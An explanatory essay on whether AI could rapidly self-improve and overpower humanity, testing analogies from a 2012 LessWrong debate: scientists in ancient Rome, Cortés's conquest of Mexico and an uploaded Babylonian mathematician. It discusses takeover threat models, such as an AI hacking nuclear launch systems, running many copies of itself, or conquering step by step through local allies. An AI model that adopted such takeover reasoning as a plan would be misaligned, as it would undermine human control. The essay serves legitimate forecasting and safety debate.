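# Time travellers, uploaded ancients and self-improving AI: what historical analogies show about AI takeoff

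## The question about AI takeoff and the comparisons used to answer it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period would last, how far the AI would get, and whether a single system could end up stronger than everyone else combined. No earlier takeoff exists to study, so people on every side of the argument use cases from human affairs, such as modern scientists in ancient Rome, a Babylonian mathematician whose mind runs on a supercomputer, or a few hundred Spanish soldiers in Mexico. Some of these cases are real events and others are thought experiments. In each, someone has a large lead in ability, knowledge, tools or speed, and people disagree about how much that lead helps.

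Two of the comparisons were set against each other in March 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, had posted *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), a long argument against donating to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's appeal to donors relied on the idea that AI might improve itself. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a post on the institute's blog for a fundraising drive that closed in January 2011, Michael Anissimov wrote that machines smarter than humans could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still more sophisticated successors.

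Kruel disputed the claim that fast computation of a simple algorithm would be enough to outsmart and overpower humanity. He asked his readers to imagine 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists travelling back in time, and whether they could "easily wipe away" the Roman Empire. He thought they could not, even with a machine gun each, because they would run out of ammunition while the Romans adapted. He also explained what each part of the analogy represented, which makes his argument easier to test than most of its kind. The group stood for an AI's initial resources, the group's knowledge for whatever the AI could work out just by thinking, the machine guns for the supercomputer it runs on, and the Roman Empire for society today.

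Yvain, another regular on the forum, began his reply with "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards...". He was alluding to Hernán Cortés, whose expedition landed in Mexico in 1519 and, with many local allies, had brought down the Aztec Empire by 1521. Yvain did not explain the comparison. He then asked whether Kruel had read the Sequences, a long series of essays on the forum, and said he was reluctant to write a full response because he thought large parts of them already dealt with some of these ideas. The comment received 22 upvotes, which openly annoyed Kruel. Yvain later called his remark about the Spaniards "a cheap shot" at an example he did not think was really relevant to AI.

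Kruel denied having said that the time travellers were bound to lose. With machine guns, he said, they might well kill the consul and wipe out the Senate. He explained in the comments that he wanted people to think about how an AI would take over the world in practice, because he felt they had been assuming it would use magic. He agreed that an AI with advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, could do it. He was asking for a mechanism, but much of his audience read his question as a prediction. The example of the Spaniards is a fair answer to the prediction that small groups always lose, but it doesn't explain how an AI would take over.

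Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about whether any scenario could satisfy a sceptic. One complained that people had already suggested dozens and that none would ever be enough, because there is always room for doubt until someone carries one out. Another replied that his doubt was massive, not a slight remaining uncertainty. He looks both ways for cars before crossing a street, he said, but he does not watch the sky for meteorites. This stalemate helps explain why history appealed to both sides.

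### The terms

An AI takeoff would be fast if an AI went from matching a competent human researcher to outperforming every research institute on earth within a year, and slow if that took thirty years.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems better. In the scenario *AI 2027*, as retold in the blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), for example, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a coding system, Agent 0, and uses it first to speed up further AI development and then to develop a successor, Agent 1.

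An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. The total time depends on how quickly the rounds shorten. Suppose, hypothetically, that every round doubles an AI's ability at research and that the first round takes twelve months. If each later round also takes twelve months, ten rounds take ten years, and there is self-improvement without an explosion. If each round takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3 months and so on), the total never exceeds 24 months, however many rounds there are. If the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still speed up, but ten of them take about 35 months, and the total grows without limit as more are added. This assumes that nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or the time an experiment takes, sets a minimum length for a round.

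I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, debated the speed from 2008, at first on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project might go from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time, an event that people on the forum nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected many teams and firms to share, sell and copy improvements, so that no single project would leave the rest of the world behind.

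Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff are different things, though one participant in the 2012 thread admitted to having treated them as the same. Another listed ways to get a fast takeoff without recursive self-improvement. A handful of crucial optimisations might be enough, even if self-improvement stalled soon afterwards. Or the world might have far more computing hardware than one AI needs, in which case the AI could expand its own mind or run many cooperating copies of itself. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without a fast takeoff, if each round takes longer than the last.

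A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. The United States did not have one between 1945 and 1949, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union still brought communist governments to power across eastern Europe against American wishes. Kruel made a similar point when he wrote that an AI which wiped out Washington would still not dominate the world. An AI that could disable every rival's weapons and computers, and keep anyone from rebuilding them, would have a decisive advantage.

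Much of the bad temper in the 2012 thread came from leaving this bar unstated. Kruel said that the Spaniards had toppled one empire and then needed more than a century to defeat the other peoples of the region. His critics accused him of moving the goalposts. The next day, Yvain set explicit winning conditions in a follow-up post, *How Would You Take Over Rome?* (2012), which turned the question into a game for a single time traveller. A player wins by becoming emperor, with most Romans acknowledging it, or by controlling a state that conquers the city of Rome. These conditions are clear, but neither requires a decisive advantage. An emperor takes over an existing state, and in 1 AD Rome had strong neighbours outside its control.

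An upload is a human mind running as a computer emulation, which could be copied or run faster than a brain. In his second comparison, Kruel asked readers to imagine a Babylonian mathematician, uploaded into a supercomputer, discovering modern science and physics. If he thought a thousand times faster than an ordinary person, the mathematician would live through a century of thought in about five weeks.

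### How a comparison becomes an argument

An argument by analogy starts from a source case, which people think they understand, and ends with a claim about a target case, which they understand less well. In general form:

1. The source case has certain properties.
2. The target case has the same properties.
3. In the source case, those properties brought about some further result.
4. So the target case will probably show that result too.

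People tend to argue about the second step, listing ways an AI is or is not like a time traveller. We should be at least as suspicious of the third. If Cortés won mainly because of his allies and an epidemic, then his victory is very weak evidence that an AI would win if it resembles him only in being outnumbered and well equipped.

One can also accept everything about the source case and still reject the conclusion. The essay *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* responds to a critic named Dean, who imagines a baby certain to grow up with an enormous IQ, but raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. Dean says the child would not go on to reinvent all of modern science. The essay agrees, since even extreme intelligence has little to work with if it lacks accumulated knowledge, but denies that this is a good analogy for superhuman AI.

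The sceptical argument from Rome, in the form in which people usually repeat it, looks like this:

1. A hundred leading modern scientists and strategists in ancient Rome would know far more than anyone around them.
2. They would still fail to overthrow the empire, because they could not turn most of what they know into tools, and whatever they brought with them would run out.
3. A new AI would stand to present-day society roughly as the group stands to Rome, with a great deal of insight and no industry of its own.
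4. So a new AI would fail to overpower humanity.

And the alarmed argument from Mexico:

1. A few hundred Spaniards led the overthrow of an empire of millions.
2. They managed it because they had certain advantages, which made up for their tiny numbers.
3. An AI could have advantages over humanity that are at least as useful.
4. So an AI could overpower humanity, however badly outnumbered.

The two conclusions do not contradict each other, because one is about what would happen and the other is about what could. An AI might be capable of winning and still lose nine times out of ten, in which case both camps would be partly right. The Mexican case is an existence proof, a single real case showing that something is possible but not how often it happens. The Roman argument is harder to establish, because it holds only if every route to victory is impossible or at least unlikely. Its second premise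 is also a guess about an event that never took place, which is why one of Kruel's critics called it an argument from fiction. But the alarmed side's third premise is a guess too, and historical evidence about Cortés cannot confirm it.

Yvain himself objected to the Roman argument's third premise in the follow-up post, giving two reasons why the comparison fails. First, modern people have more knowledge and better tools than the Romans had, but not much more raw intelligence, whereas an AI would have an advantage in intelligence itself. Second, a high-tech civilisation offers a clever troublemaker many more openings than Rome did, such as hacking a nuclear launch system. He concluded that the difficulty of taking over Rome might be an upper bound on how hard it would be for an AI to take over the modern world.

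If Yvain is right that Rome is an upper bound on the difficulty, a good plan for conquering Rome would be bad news, but a failure there would not be reassuring, because the modern task might be easier. The bound is disputable, though. Kruel thought that an AI would have a much harder time than his time travellers, because it is fragile and depends on a technological civilisation to keep it running. Yvain's rules also let the player know the future. One commenter on the game proposed winning over the future emperor Tiberius with accurate prophecies, and another pointed out that an AI would have no such foreknowledge. Rome is an upper bound only if the advantages that Yvain listed outweigh the ones that an AI lacks, and neither he nor Kruel tried to measure that.

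Setting out numbered premises has a trap in it, and Kruel fell into it elsewhere in his post. He gave five conditions for a foom and treated its probability as the probability that all five hold together:

P(foom) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

The first three premises were that fast self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. But whatever is economically feasible is already possible in the other two senses, so P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3) equals P(P3), and anyone who discounts separately for each premise counts the same doubt three times. One critic gave the example of two premises at 99 per cent each, which together give 0.99², or about 98 per cent. If each is split into three finer premises, and none of the six is allowed more than 99 per cent, the answer falls to 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, without any new evidence. Others objected that a foom does not require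 all five conditions, because it could happen without being the default outcome (P4) and could happen a thousand years from now, whereas P5 required quick development. Kruel admitted the double counting. The same caution applies to the arguments from Rome and Mexico, since a long list of things that would have to go right is not by itself evidence that they would go wrong.

### Three conclusions that the comparisons run together

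A commenter in the 2012 thread gave a deliberately exaggerated version of an argument he thought he kept encountering: an AI can make itself smarter, so it will become almost infinitely smart, so it will acquire godlike powers. His main opponent replied that infinite intelligence is physically impossible but also unnecessary, since "much smarter than us" would do. This fixes the second step but doesn't show that greater intelligence would bring such power. The argument needs separate support for the claims that AI could improve quickly, that AI could transform technology quickly, and that one AI could overpower everyone else.

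Any of them can be true without the others. An AI could go from competent to astonishing at mathematics and programming within a year while factories, mines and clinical trials carried on at their usual pace, so AI would have improved quickly but technology as a whole would not. Twenty firms with AIs of about equal ability could together remake medicine and manufacturing in a decade without any of them gaining a decisive advantage. It may even be possible to gain power using AI with little or no general intelligence. Kruel, the sceptic in this debate, told a commenter that he worried more about narrow research tools in the hands of hostile people, who could use discoveries in biotechnology or nanotechnology to control large groups.

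The example of the Babylonian mathematician is mostly relevant to how quickly AI could improve. The question is whether more thinking alone would give him new ideas and better ways of thinking, or whether he would also need experiments and other people's discoveries. Kruel used the example this way, arguing that even with a full explanation of how his own mind works, the Babylonian would still have to find the improvements, with nothing to show him where they are. The example is also relevant to the pace of technology, because technology builds on science, but not to who would win a fight.

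The example of the scientists in Rome bears mainly on how quickly AI could transform technology. The scientists arrive with the knowledge they need, so the example is about how hard it is to turn knowledge into things, not how hard it is to discover it. People also quote it as evidence on whether an AI could overpower everyone, because Kruel posed it as a question about conquest. It is weaker evidence on that, since a time traveller might take Rome by marriage, money or religion without manufacturing anything that a Roman could not. It has no bearing on how fast an AI could improve, because the scientists don't become any cleverer.

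The conquistadors are relevant only to whether one side could overpower another. They did not become more intelligent during the campaign or set off an industrial revolution in Mexico, so their success is not evidence for a fast takeoff. It is also unclear evidence of what intelligence can do. Yvain partly conceded this when he suggested that one Spaniard with smallpox would be a slightly better comparison than 530 Spaniards. That one man could spread the disease without a plan, weapons or much intelligence.

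## Modern scientists in ancient Rome: knowledge without tools

Kruel expected his hundred scientists and strategists to fail in Rome because they could not turn what they know into equipment. With the unstated steps filled in, his reasons are:

1. Most of what the group knows is useless without tools, materials and skilled workers that Rome does not have.
2. Producing those would take decades, and most of the labour would have to come from other people.
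3. During those decades the Romans could copy, rob or kill the newcomers.

His own example in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* was the machine gun. A gun that fires 600 rounds a minute uses up 1,000 rounds in 100 seconds. If each of the hundred brought 1,000 rounds, they would have 100,000 in total. The Roman army of 1 AD had about 280,000 men, split roughly evenly between its 28 legions and its auxiliary troops. Armies usually flee long before all their soldiers are dead, so the group might win its first few battles easily, but then it would need more ammunition.

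Gwern, a prolific writer on the forum, replied that even he, an archer, knew the formula for black powder: saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur. Charcoal was everywhere, and Sicily, one of Rome's oldest provinces, was among the world's largest exporters of sulphur in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He suspected that saltpetre would be easy to get too, but makers without a natural deposit have to let manure and earth rot for a year or more and then wash out the salts. A patient group could do that in Rome. But a modern cartridge also needs a brass case of exactly the right size and a primer that explodes when the firing pin hits it, and chemists had no suitable primer until about 1800. So the group could probably have made bombs and crude bronze cannon within a few years, but not more cartridges for the guns it brought.

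One exchange in the thread was about the decades of labour needed. A commenter called Bugmaster said that you could enslave everyone on the continent and still not make a single computer processor. With patience, luck and a long life, you might get something going within a century, but the Romans would have that century to stop you. His opponent replied that an upload might have centuries without interference, because it could live through thousands of years of thought before people began to discuss the danger. Another commenter, asr, answered that Bugmaster meant a century of action by other people, not a century of thinking. People would still have to dig the mine and train the smiths, however long the upload spent planning.

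This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that a century is the right figure. Between ancient Rome and the processor, people spent some of the time building things and some finding out what to build. The time travellers can skip the finding out, so the argument depends on how much time went into each.

### How a society forgets its earlier steps

In 2020, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, considered whether some people could take over the world if sent back in time, a question her acquaintances had discussed. She found it implausible. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and technique that no individual could work out alone. Grace suggested that a society keeps something like the best current set of instructions and throws much of the rest away, though people often picture cumulative culture as a growing pile of ideas.

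Suppose people in 1200 have artefacts A(1200) and instructions K(1200) for making more of them. Over a generation they work out how to use what they have to make something better:

A(1200) + K(1200) → A(1220)

They then learn K(1220), how to make 1220 artefacts out of 1220 artefacts. Their children inherit A(1220) and K(1220), while the older tools wear out and the older methods fall out of use. After 41 twenty-year rounds, people in 2020 have A(2020) and K(2020). If they went back to 1200, they would have K(2020) and A(1200), a combination nobody has ever needed instructions for.

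She chose the bicycle as her example because it is unusually simple. Most people can't draw one correctly, but an expert who builds bicycles at home could probably show people in 1200 the idea, using wood, cast iron and leather, if local craftsmen were willing to help. Grace guessed that the result would be hard to ride, because the expert has no machines for making bicycle parts and doesn't know how those machines work. She thought that an engineer who specialises in microwave ovens or silicon chips would achieve almost nothing.

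In a stronger version she moved the whole of 2020 society to 1200, so that every living expert was available. The experts might still fail if all their combined knowledge assumes they start with 2020 equipment. One reader added that the move would make the society enormously poorer, and that many of the experts would have to go into farming and construction. This understates the problem, because the farms of 1200 fed something like 400 million people and could not have fed nearly eight billion more.

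Grace offered her account as a question, and some good evidence supports it. Smiths in the Middle East made patterned "Damascus" blades from imported steel until around the eighteenth century, then lost the technique. The usual explanation today is that the pattern depended on traces of vanadium or similar metals in ore from particular mines, so when that ore ran out, the same steps produced ordinary blades. The United States had a similar problem in the 2000s, when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. The engineers had records and a new plant, but the product was wrong. They eventually found that the process needed an impurity in the old raw material, which modern purification was removing. In both cases, the process depended on impurities that nobody had known to record.

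But societies forget less than the simple model implies. Grace's readers pointed out that archaeologists and historians study old methods, and that people still know how to smelt bronze. Mathematics hardly fits the model, since a proof works the same way with or without modern tools. One reader thought that a clever modern person could have a good career as a mathematician in 1200 by reconstructing what they remembered from school. This suggests that Kruel chose the wrong hundred people, because world-renowned scientists mostly know how to get results with modern equipment. A blacksmith, a potter and a historian of metalworking would be much more useful in Rome.

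The bicycle example led to a bet. Oliver Habryka, who led the team running LessWrong, objected that the drawing experiments give people only about five minutes. He was very confident that he could work out a bicycle in a day or two. Another reader thought he probably couldn't, and they bet $500 at even odds. Habryka could work with a friend who was not a bicycle expert either. The two sides considered asking an outside expert to list the important features in advance and requiring about 90 per cent of them, but never fully settled what would count as understanding a bicycle. Habryka and the friend recorded themselves working and drew designs they felt confident about. The two sides annulled the bet because it was hard to tell from the videos whether the detail was good enough.

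A clear win for Habryka would have been evidence that people can reconstruct more than they can recall in five minutes, which is relevant to how much the hundred would know. It would not have shown that he could build a bicycle. His opponent said he would be most surprised if Habryka could build a reasonable one in a month from hardware-store materials, a much better starting point than 1200. Habryka didn't want to spend a month on it. Another reader mentioned that a good bicycle needs ball bearings, which you can't see by looking at the bicycle.

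Readers gave very different estimates of how long it would take to reach modern technology. One thought people who already had the right knowledge could cut each twenty-year step to one year, which would take them from 1200 to 2020 in 41 years. Another guessed three to ten generations, or 75 to 250 years at 25 years a generation, even if everyone had a modern education and there were no wars. These are only intuitions, but even the optimistic one supports Kruel's "decades" if the aim is to reach the present.

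### Three production chains

A production chain is the sequence of materials, tools and skills that must exist before someone can make a given artefact. If an artefact *x* needs inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, the shortest time to get it is:

T(x) = t(x) + max{T(a), T(b), T(c)}

Here t(x) is the time to make *x* once all its inputs are ready, and T is zero for anything Rome already had. More workers can shorten individual steps and work on *a*, *b* and *c* at the same time, but nobody can grind a lens before there is glass. If thirty steps must happen in sequence, and each takes two years however many people work on it, the chain takes sixty years.

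*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends a similar exercise for forecasting AI. It suggests stating assumptions, such as how many AI workers there are and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop a particular technology. An AI would start from today's factories, so it would have to build fewer intermediate tools than a time traveller in Rome. The advantage of doing the exercise for Rome is that we know how the technologies turned out.

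Rome was a reasonable place to start. *Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Roman economy, opens with the second-century orator Aelius Aristides, who claimed that goods from every region reached the city in every season, and that "what one does not see here does not exist". He was flattering his hosts, but a traveller with money could buy iron, lead, tin, copper, glass, leather and skilled labour.

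A stirrup needs only leather or iron, so a Roman workshop could make a pair in a day. Their military value is less certain. A player of Yvain's game in *How Would You Take Over Rome?* expected stirrups to give cavalry a serious edge. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that stirrups made mounted knights possible, and through them feudal society. Many later historians think he overstated the effect, and Roman horsemen already had four-horned saddles that held them in place.

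The horse collar is an even better reason to be careful about inventions that seem easy. Early twentieth-century experiments seemed to show that ancient harnesses choked the horse, and Gwern had long found it bizarre that people took a millennium or two to fix this. Another forum member found that researchers in the 1970s had tested more accurate reconstructions, and that horses wearing them pulled nearly as much as horses with modern collars. The collar did make horses more useful for ploughing, but a time traveller who brought it to Rome would not have transformed transport.

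A simple printing press takes a little longer. Rome had metals for type and, at least by the later first century, screw presses. But one player pointed out that you also need paper, a book that many people already want (the Bible does not exist yet) and a lot of capital just to demonstrate the machine to sceptical officials. Parchment is a poor substitute for paper, since one copy of Gutenberg's Bible on it took the skins of about 170 animals. Making paper from rags is not difficult once you know how, so the whole project looks like a few years' work.

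**A steam engine** is much harder. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of a mine, used atmospheric pressure rather than high-pressure steam to drive its piston. Cold water sprayed into a steam-filled cylinder condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure is about 14.7 pounds per square inch. The piston was about 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches, so the most force it could have given was about 5,100 pounds. Any gap around the piston lets in air, which weakens the vacuum and reduces the force.

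Nobody in 1712 could bore a wide cylinder accurately. According to the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, holes bored before Newcomen's engine were rarely more than a few inches across. In 1769, the engineer John Smeaton designed a mill for larger cylinders at the Carron ironworks in Scotland. Its rotating cutting head was supported only loosely, at the driving end, so its weight made it cut mainly along the bottom of the cylinder. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, quotes a historian who called the machine "by no means satisfactory".

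The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in about 1775. The Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775* describes his mill, which was driven by a waterwheel, as the first to use a boring bar supported at both ends. James Watt wrote that Wilkinson's error on a cylinder 72 inches across would be at most the thickness of a thin sixpence. If that was about a millimetre, the error was at most one part in 1,800.

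Newcomen had managed without this accuracy because he could seal his piston with leather and a layer of water. Watt couldn't do the same, because he saved fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and water on top of the piston would have cooled it. The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* says that the success of his engine depended entirely on keeping the piston steam-tight. Watt had the idea in 1765, and his first commercial engines started work in 1776. Other jobs and a shortage of money account for some of the delay, but for part of that time he was in the same position as Kruel's scientists, because he knew what he wanted and no workshop could make it.

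This history supports Kruel's point that tools are needed, but gives less support to his timetable. Wilkinson's mill came 63 years after Newcomen's engine, and a large part of the solution was to support the boring bar at both ends. Someone who already knew that could try it in Rome, which had waterwheels and wrought iron. Rome had no industry for casting large iron cylinders, but Newcomen's early ones were brass, and Roman founders cast large bronze statues and made bronze piston pumps. A Newcomen engine therefore looks possible within ten years or so, given a rich patron and an engineer who knew the details. It would probably have been little help in conquering an empire, though. One of Yvain's players noted that early steam engines were so inefficient that a horse was more practical unless you had plenty of coal nearby.

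**A microchip** starts as quartz. Workers heat the quartz with carbon in an electric furnace at about 2,000 °C to get crude silicon, then turn the silicon into a volatile liquid and distil it until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. They grow a large crystal from the purified silicon, slice it, and polish the slices. Then they coat each slice with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a lens, etch the pattern and add traces of other elements, repeating these steps many times. The furnace needs a power station. The later steps need vacuum pumps, extremely pure gases and instruments that measure things far too small to see, each with its own long production chain.

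Grace's problem is most severe for computer chips, because engineers now use computers to design them and to run the factories that make them. Engineers built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without this help, so it is possible to start from simpler equipment. But few people working today have ever done so, and they would still need the industry of 1958. Bugmaster's estimate of a century seems reasonable for a processor, and may even be too short.

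### Novels as evidence

Gwern called Kruel's thought experiment an argument from fiction. Another commenter accused Kruel of generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating an invented story as if it had happened.

Gwern's criticism was a bit odd, because in the same comment he cited *Rome Sweet Rome*, a story James Erwin began on Reddit in 2011, in which a unit of US Marines is sent to the Rome of Augustus and does well. Erwin's story is no better evidence that the group would win than Kruel's guess is that it would lose.

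The older novels have the same weakness, because their authors also decided what would succeed. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), Hank Morgan, who has worked in an arms factory, secretly industrialises sixth-century England. Near the end, he and a small band kill 25,000 knights with electric fences, floodwater and Gatling guns. L. Sprague de Camp's *Lest Darkness Fall*, which first appeared in 1939, is more believable. Its hero, an archaeologist in sixth-century Rome, raises money by selling brandy and teaching modern arithmetic, then introduces printing and a semaphore telegraph, but fails to make usable gunpowder.

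The criticism is fair if someone treats the imagined result as evidence. But it doesn't refute Kruel's argument, which rests on claims about particular steps, such as how hard it is to replace ammunition. We can check those claims against metallurgy and history, as with the steam engine. We can also look at real people who carried techniques to less equipped places.

### People who carried techniques abroad

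William Adams, an English pilot, reached Japan in April 1600 on a Dutch ship with about two dozen sick and starving survivors. He had been apprenticed to a shipbuilder near London but had spent his career as a navigator. A few years later Tokugawa Ieyasu, the country's new ruler, asked him to build a European-style ship. By his own account, Adams replied that he was no carpenter, and Ieyasu told him to try anyway. Adams built a ship of about 80 tons and then one of about 120 tons, which carried a party of stranded Spaniards to Mexico in 1610.

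Adams brought his training and a few shipmates, who may have known more carpentry than he did. Japan already had skilled shipwrights, timber, iron and a ruler who could order people to help. Adams taught the shipwrights a different way of building ships, and the ships took a few years in all.

Samuel Slater worked even faster. He had apprenticed in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, and in 1789 he left for the United States. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, so he carried the designs in his head. In January 1790 he reached Pawtucket, Rhode Island, where the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines that did not work properly. By December, eleven months later, Slater was spinning cotton by water power.

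Brown's firm supplied Slater with the money and the building, and a local woodworker made the frames. Oziel Wilkinson, a blacksmith who had been making anchors in Pawtucket since about 1784, supplied ironwork with his son David, who later invented an important screw-cutting lathe. Arkwright had patented his spinning frame in 1769, so Slater was about twenty years ahead of the people around him, and nearly all the tools he needed were already in town.

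Sometimes one missing technique delayed production. In 1543, according to a Japanese chronicle written about sixty years later, the lord of the island of Tanegashima bought two matchlock guns from Portuguese traders and told his swordsmith to copy them. The smith could make the barrel but could not work out how to close its end, which needed a screw thread. He learned how from a foreign smith who arrived the following year, and Japanese workshops were soon making guns in large numbers.

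Sometimes the transfer failed. Mårten Triewald, a Swede, spent about ten years in England, where he worked on Newcomen engines. He went home in 1726 and built one at the Dannemora iron mine. Despite his experience and Sweden's metalworkers, who were among the best in Europe, the engine kept breaking down, and the mine gave up on it within about ten years. Failures like this are probably more common than they look, because people write more biographies of men who succeeded, like Slater.

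So a person who knows a technique well can sometimes establish it abroad within a few years, if local workshops can already do most of the work it requires. This is more encouraging than the sceptics' view that knowledge is useless without a whole civilisation behind it. But Slater was about two decades ahead of his hosts, while Kruel's scientists would be two thousand years ahead. We can't learn much from these cases about how fast anyone could close a gap that large.

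### Is a small lead enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied to Grace that the size of the gap didn't matter much. He agreed that time travellers would have to build many generations of equipment to reach modern technology, but said they could take over the world without it. They would only need to be slightly ahead of local technology, and only their best troops would need the new weapons. After winning one region, they could use its army to win the next. His examples included the ships that Cortés's shipbuilder made with local labour. He thought the takeover might take twenty years or less starting from 1700, and perhaps two hundred starting from the Stone Age, mainly because travel was slower then.

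This is a strong reply to the list of things Rome could not make. The group does not need microchips to beat an army that fights with swords; bronze cannon might be enough. The cases of Slater and Adams are evidence that newcomers can introduce a modest improvement quickly.

Kokotajlo was too optimistic about how much work the travellers could skip. He said that knowing something is possible gets you 90 per cent of the way, and that remembering roughly how it worked gets you to 99. That may be true of the stirrup, but penicillin, which one of Yvain's players thought would by itself make him the richest man in Rome, was hard to produce even in a modern laboratory. Alexander Fleming described it in 1929. When doctors in Oxford gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection, in February 1941, they had so little that they extracted some from his urine to reuse. He began to get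 better, then the supply ran out and he died. The researchers had the right mould and knew what it did, but they could not yet make penicillin in quantity.

A small lead also tends to be easy to copy, because the things a traveller could build soonest are often the quickest for others to copy. One of Yvain's players planned to buy a plantation in Spain, get rich with better farming, and have smiths make advanced weapons in secret under guard. His critics replied that the provincial governor would notice a man hiring metalworkers and hiding their work, that someone could bribe the guards, and that any educated Roman who saw a pulley system could understand it. The secrecy would also hinder the trade that was supposed to fund the plan.

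Some techniques are exceptions because they are simple to use but hard to guess from the outside. The Byzantine Empire kept the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid incendiary weapon, from its enemies for centuries. When the Bulgars captured a stock of it in the early ninth century, along with the tubes for spraying it, they seem to have been unable to use it. Gunpowder might give the time travellers a similar advantage for a time. But the Byzantines already had a state and a navy when they got Greek fire, while the time travellers would have to acquire both while protecting their secret.

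In the real cases, the benefits mostly went to people who already had power. Ieyasu gave Adams an estate and a high rank, but for years refused to let him go home. Japanese warlords used the new guns against each other, and the Portuguese who had brought them got some profitable trade. Slater became rich, but by the end of 1809 dozens of other American cotton mills were running. However, neither Adams nor Slater was trying to take over anything, so their cases are weak evidence about whether someone who tried would succeed.

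A time traveller could also get into trouble with the authorities. Another of Yvain's players retold a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor Tiberius a glass vessel that dented instead of breaking. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew the secret, and when the man said no, had him killed in case the invention made gold less valuable. Pliny, one of the writers who recorded the story, doubted that it was true, but someone planning to demonstrate gunpowder at court would still have reason to worry about a similar reaction.

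Kokotajlo accepted some of these difficulties, saying that it would take the right sort of person, with political skill and careful preparation, and that one traveller would have a much harder time than a few hundred. By his count, going from one person to the whole world means growing by about eight factors of ten, and a few hundred travellers start with two of those. Nearly all the remaining growth would have to come from persuading or forcing local people to join. An engineer has no special advantage at that, and plenty of Romans were good at it. In 69 AD four men held the throne in turn, none with better technology than the others, and three were dead by the end of the year.

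## The uploaded Babylonian mathematician: ability without accumulated knowledge

Kruel's hundred scientists had modern knowledge but no modern tools. His Babylonian mathematician has neither, only ability and an enormous amount of time. Suppose he lived in about 1800 BCE and his upload does a million years of thinking every calendar year. Would he reach modern mathematics? Would he reach modern science, or design a better version of his own mind?

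Kruel spent only a few sentences on the case in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, but he clearly doubted it. He complained that anyone who expects a yes is assuming that the man "could brute-force conceptual revolutions". His argument seems to be:

1. Big new ideas come from many people with different interests, from experiments and from luck, so one able mind can't produce them just by thinking faster.
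2. A new AI would be in the same position with respect to ideas that nobody has had yet.
3. So running an AI very fast would not take it far beyond us.

He also agreed that some insights would obviously arrive sooner if the whole Babylonian world ran faster, but asked how many of them depend on experiments. In another variant, he asked whether a chimpanzee's brain, sped up a million times, would quickly reach human-level intelligence. Presumably it wouldn't, but this tells us little about the Babylonian, who doesn't lack ability. Human brains have probably changed very little in 3,800 years, and a Babylonian baby adopted today would learn calculus about as easily as anyone else.

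### What he knew and what he lacked

Babylonian scribes calculated in base 60, which survives in our minutes and seconds. A small clay tablet at Yale, YBC 7289, has a drawing of a square with its diagonals and a number that we would write as 1;24,51,10. In modern terms this is:

1 + 24/60 + 51/60² + 10/60³ ≈ 1.414213

The square root of two is about 1.4142136, so the scribe's value is correct to better than one part in two million. Another tablet, Plimpton 322, has fifteen rows of numbers describing right-angled triangles. One row has a short side of 12,709 and a diagonal of 18,541, which give a long side of exactly 13,500. Scholars disagree about how the scribe found these numbers, but measuring triangles would not have been precise enough.

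Scribes could also solve what we call quadratic equations. In one problem, the area of a square plus its side comes to 3/4, or x² + x = 3/4. The scribe's instructions are to halve 1, multiply the half by itself to get 1/4, add that to 3/4 to get 1, take the square root, and subtract the half, which gives 1/2. The scribe surely knew that this method works for any problem of this kind, but he could write the general method down only by working through more examples.

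François Viète, a French lawyer, began using letters for known as well as unknown quantities in 1591. With later improvements to his notation, anyone can state the whole family of problems in one line:

if x² + bx = c, then x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2

The Babylonian also lacked general proof, which Greek mathematicians developed more than a thousand years after him. He did follow step-by-step procedures, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth has described the tablets as containing algorithms. But no one described a single machine that could carry out any such procedure until Alan Turing did in 1936. This is a serious gap for an upload who wants to improve himself, because he wouldn't understand what it means to be a program running on such a machine.

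We can distinguish ability, knowledge and method. Ability is how quickly the scribe learns, how much he can hold in mind and how well he spots patterns. Knowledge is the results he has, such as the value of √2. A method, such as algebraic notation, proof or the controlled experiment, is a way of working that helps with problems nobody has solved yet. A modern fifteen-year-old can solve quadratics that would give the scribe trouble, though she is no cleverer than he was. She learned her method just as she learned her facts, but the method makes her later work easier, as extra ability would.

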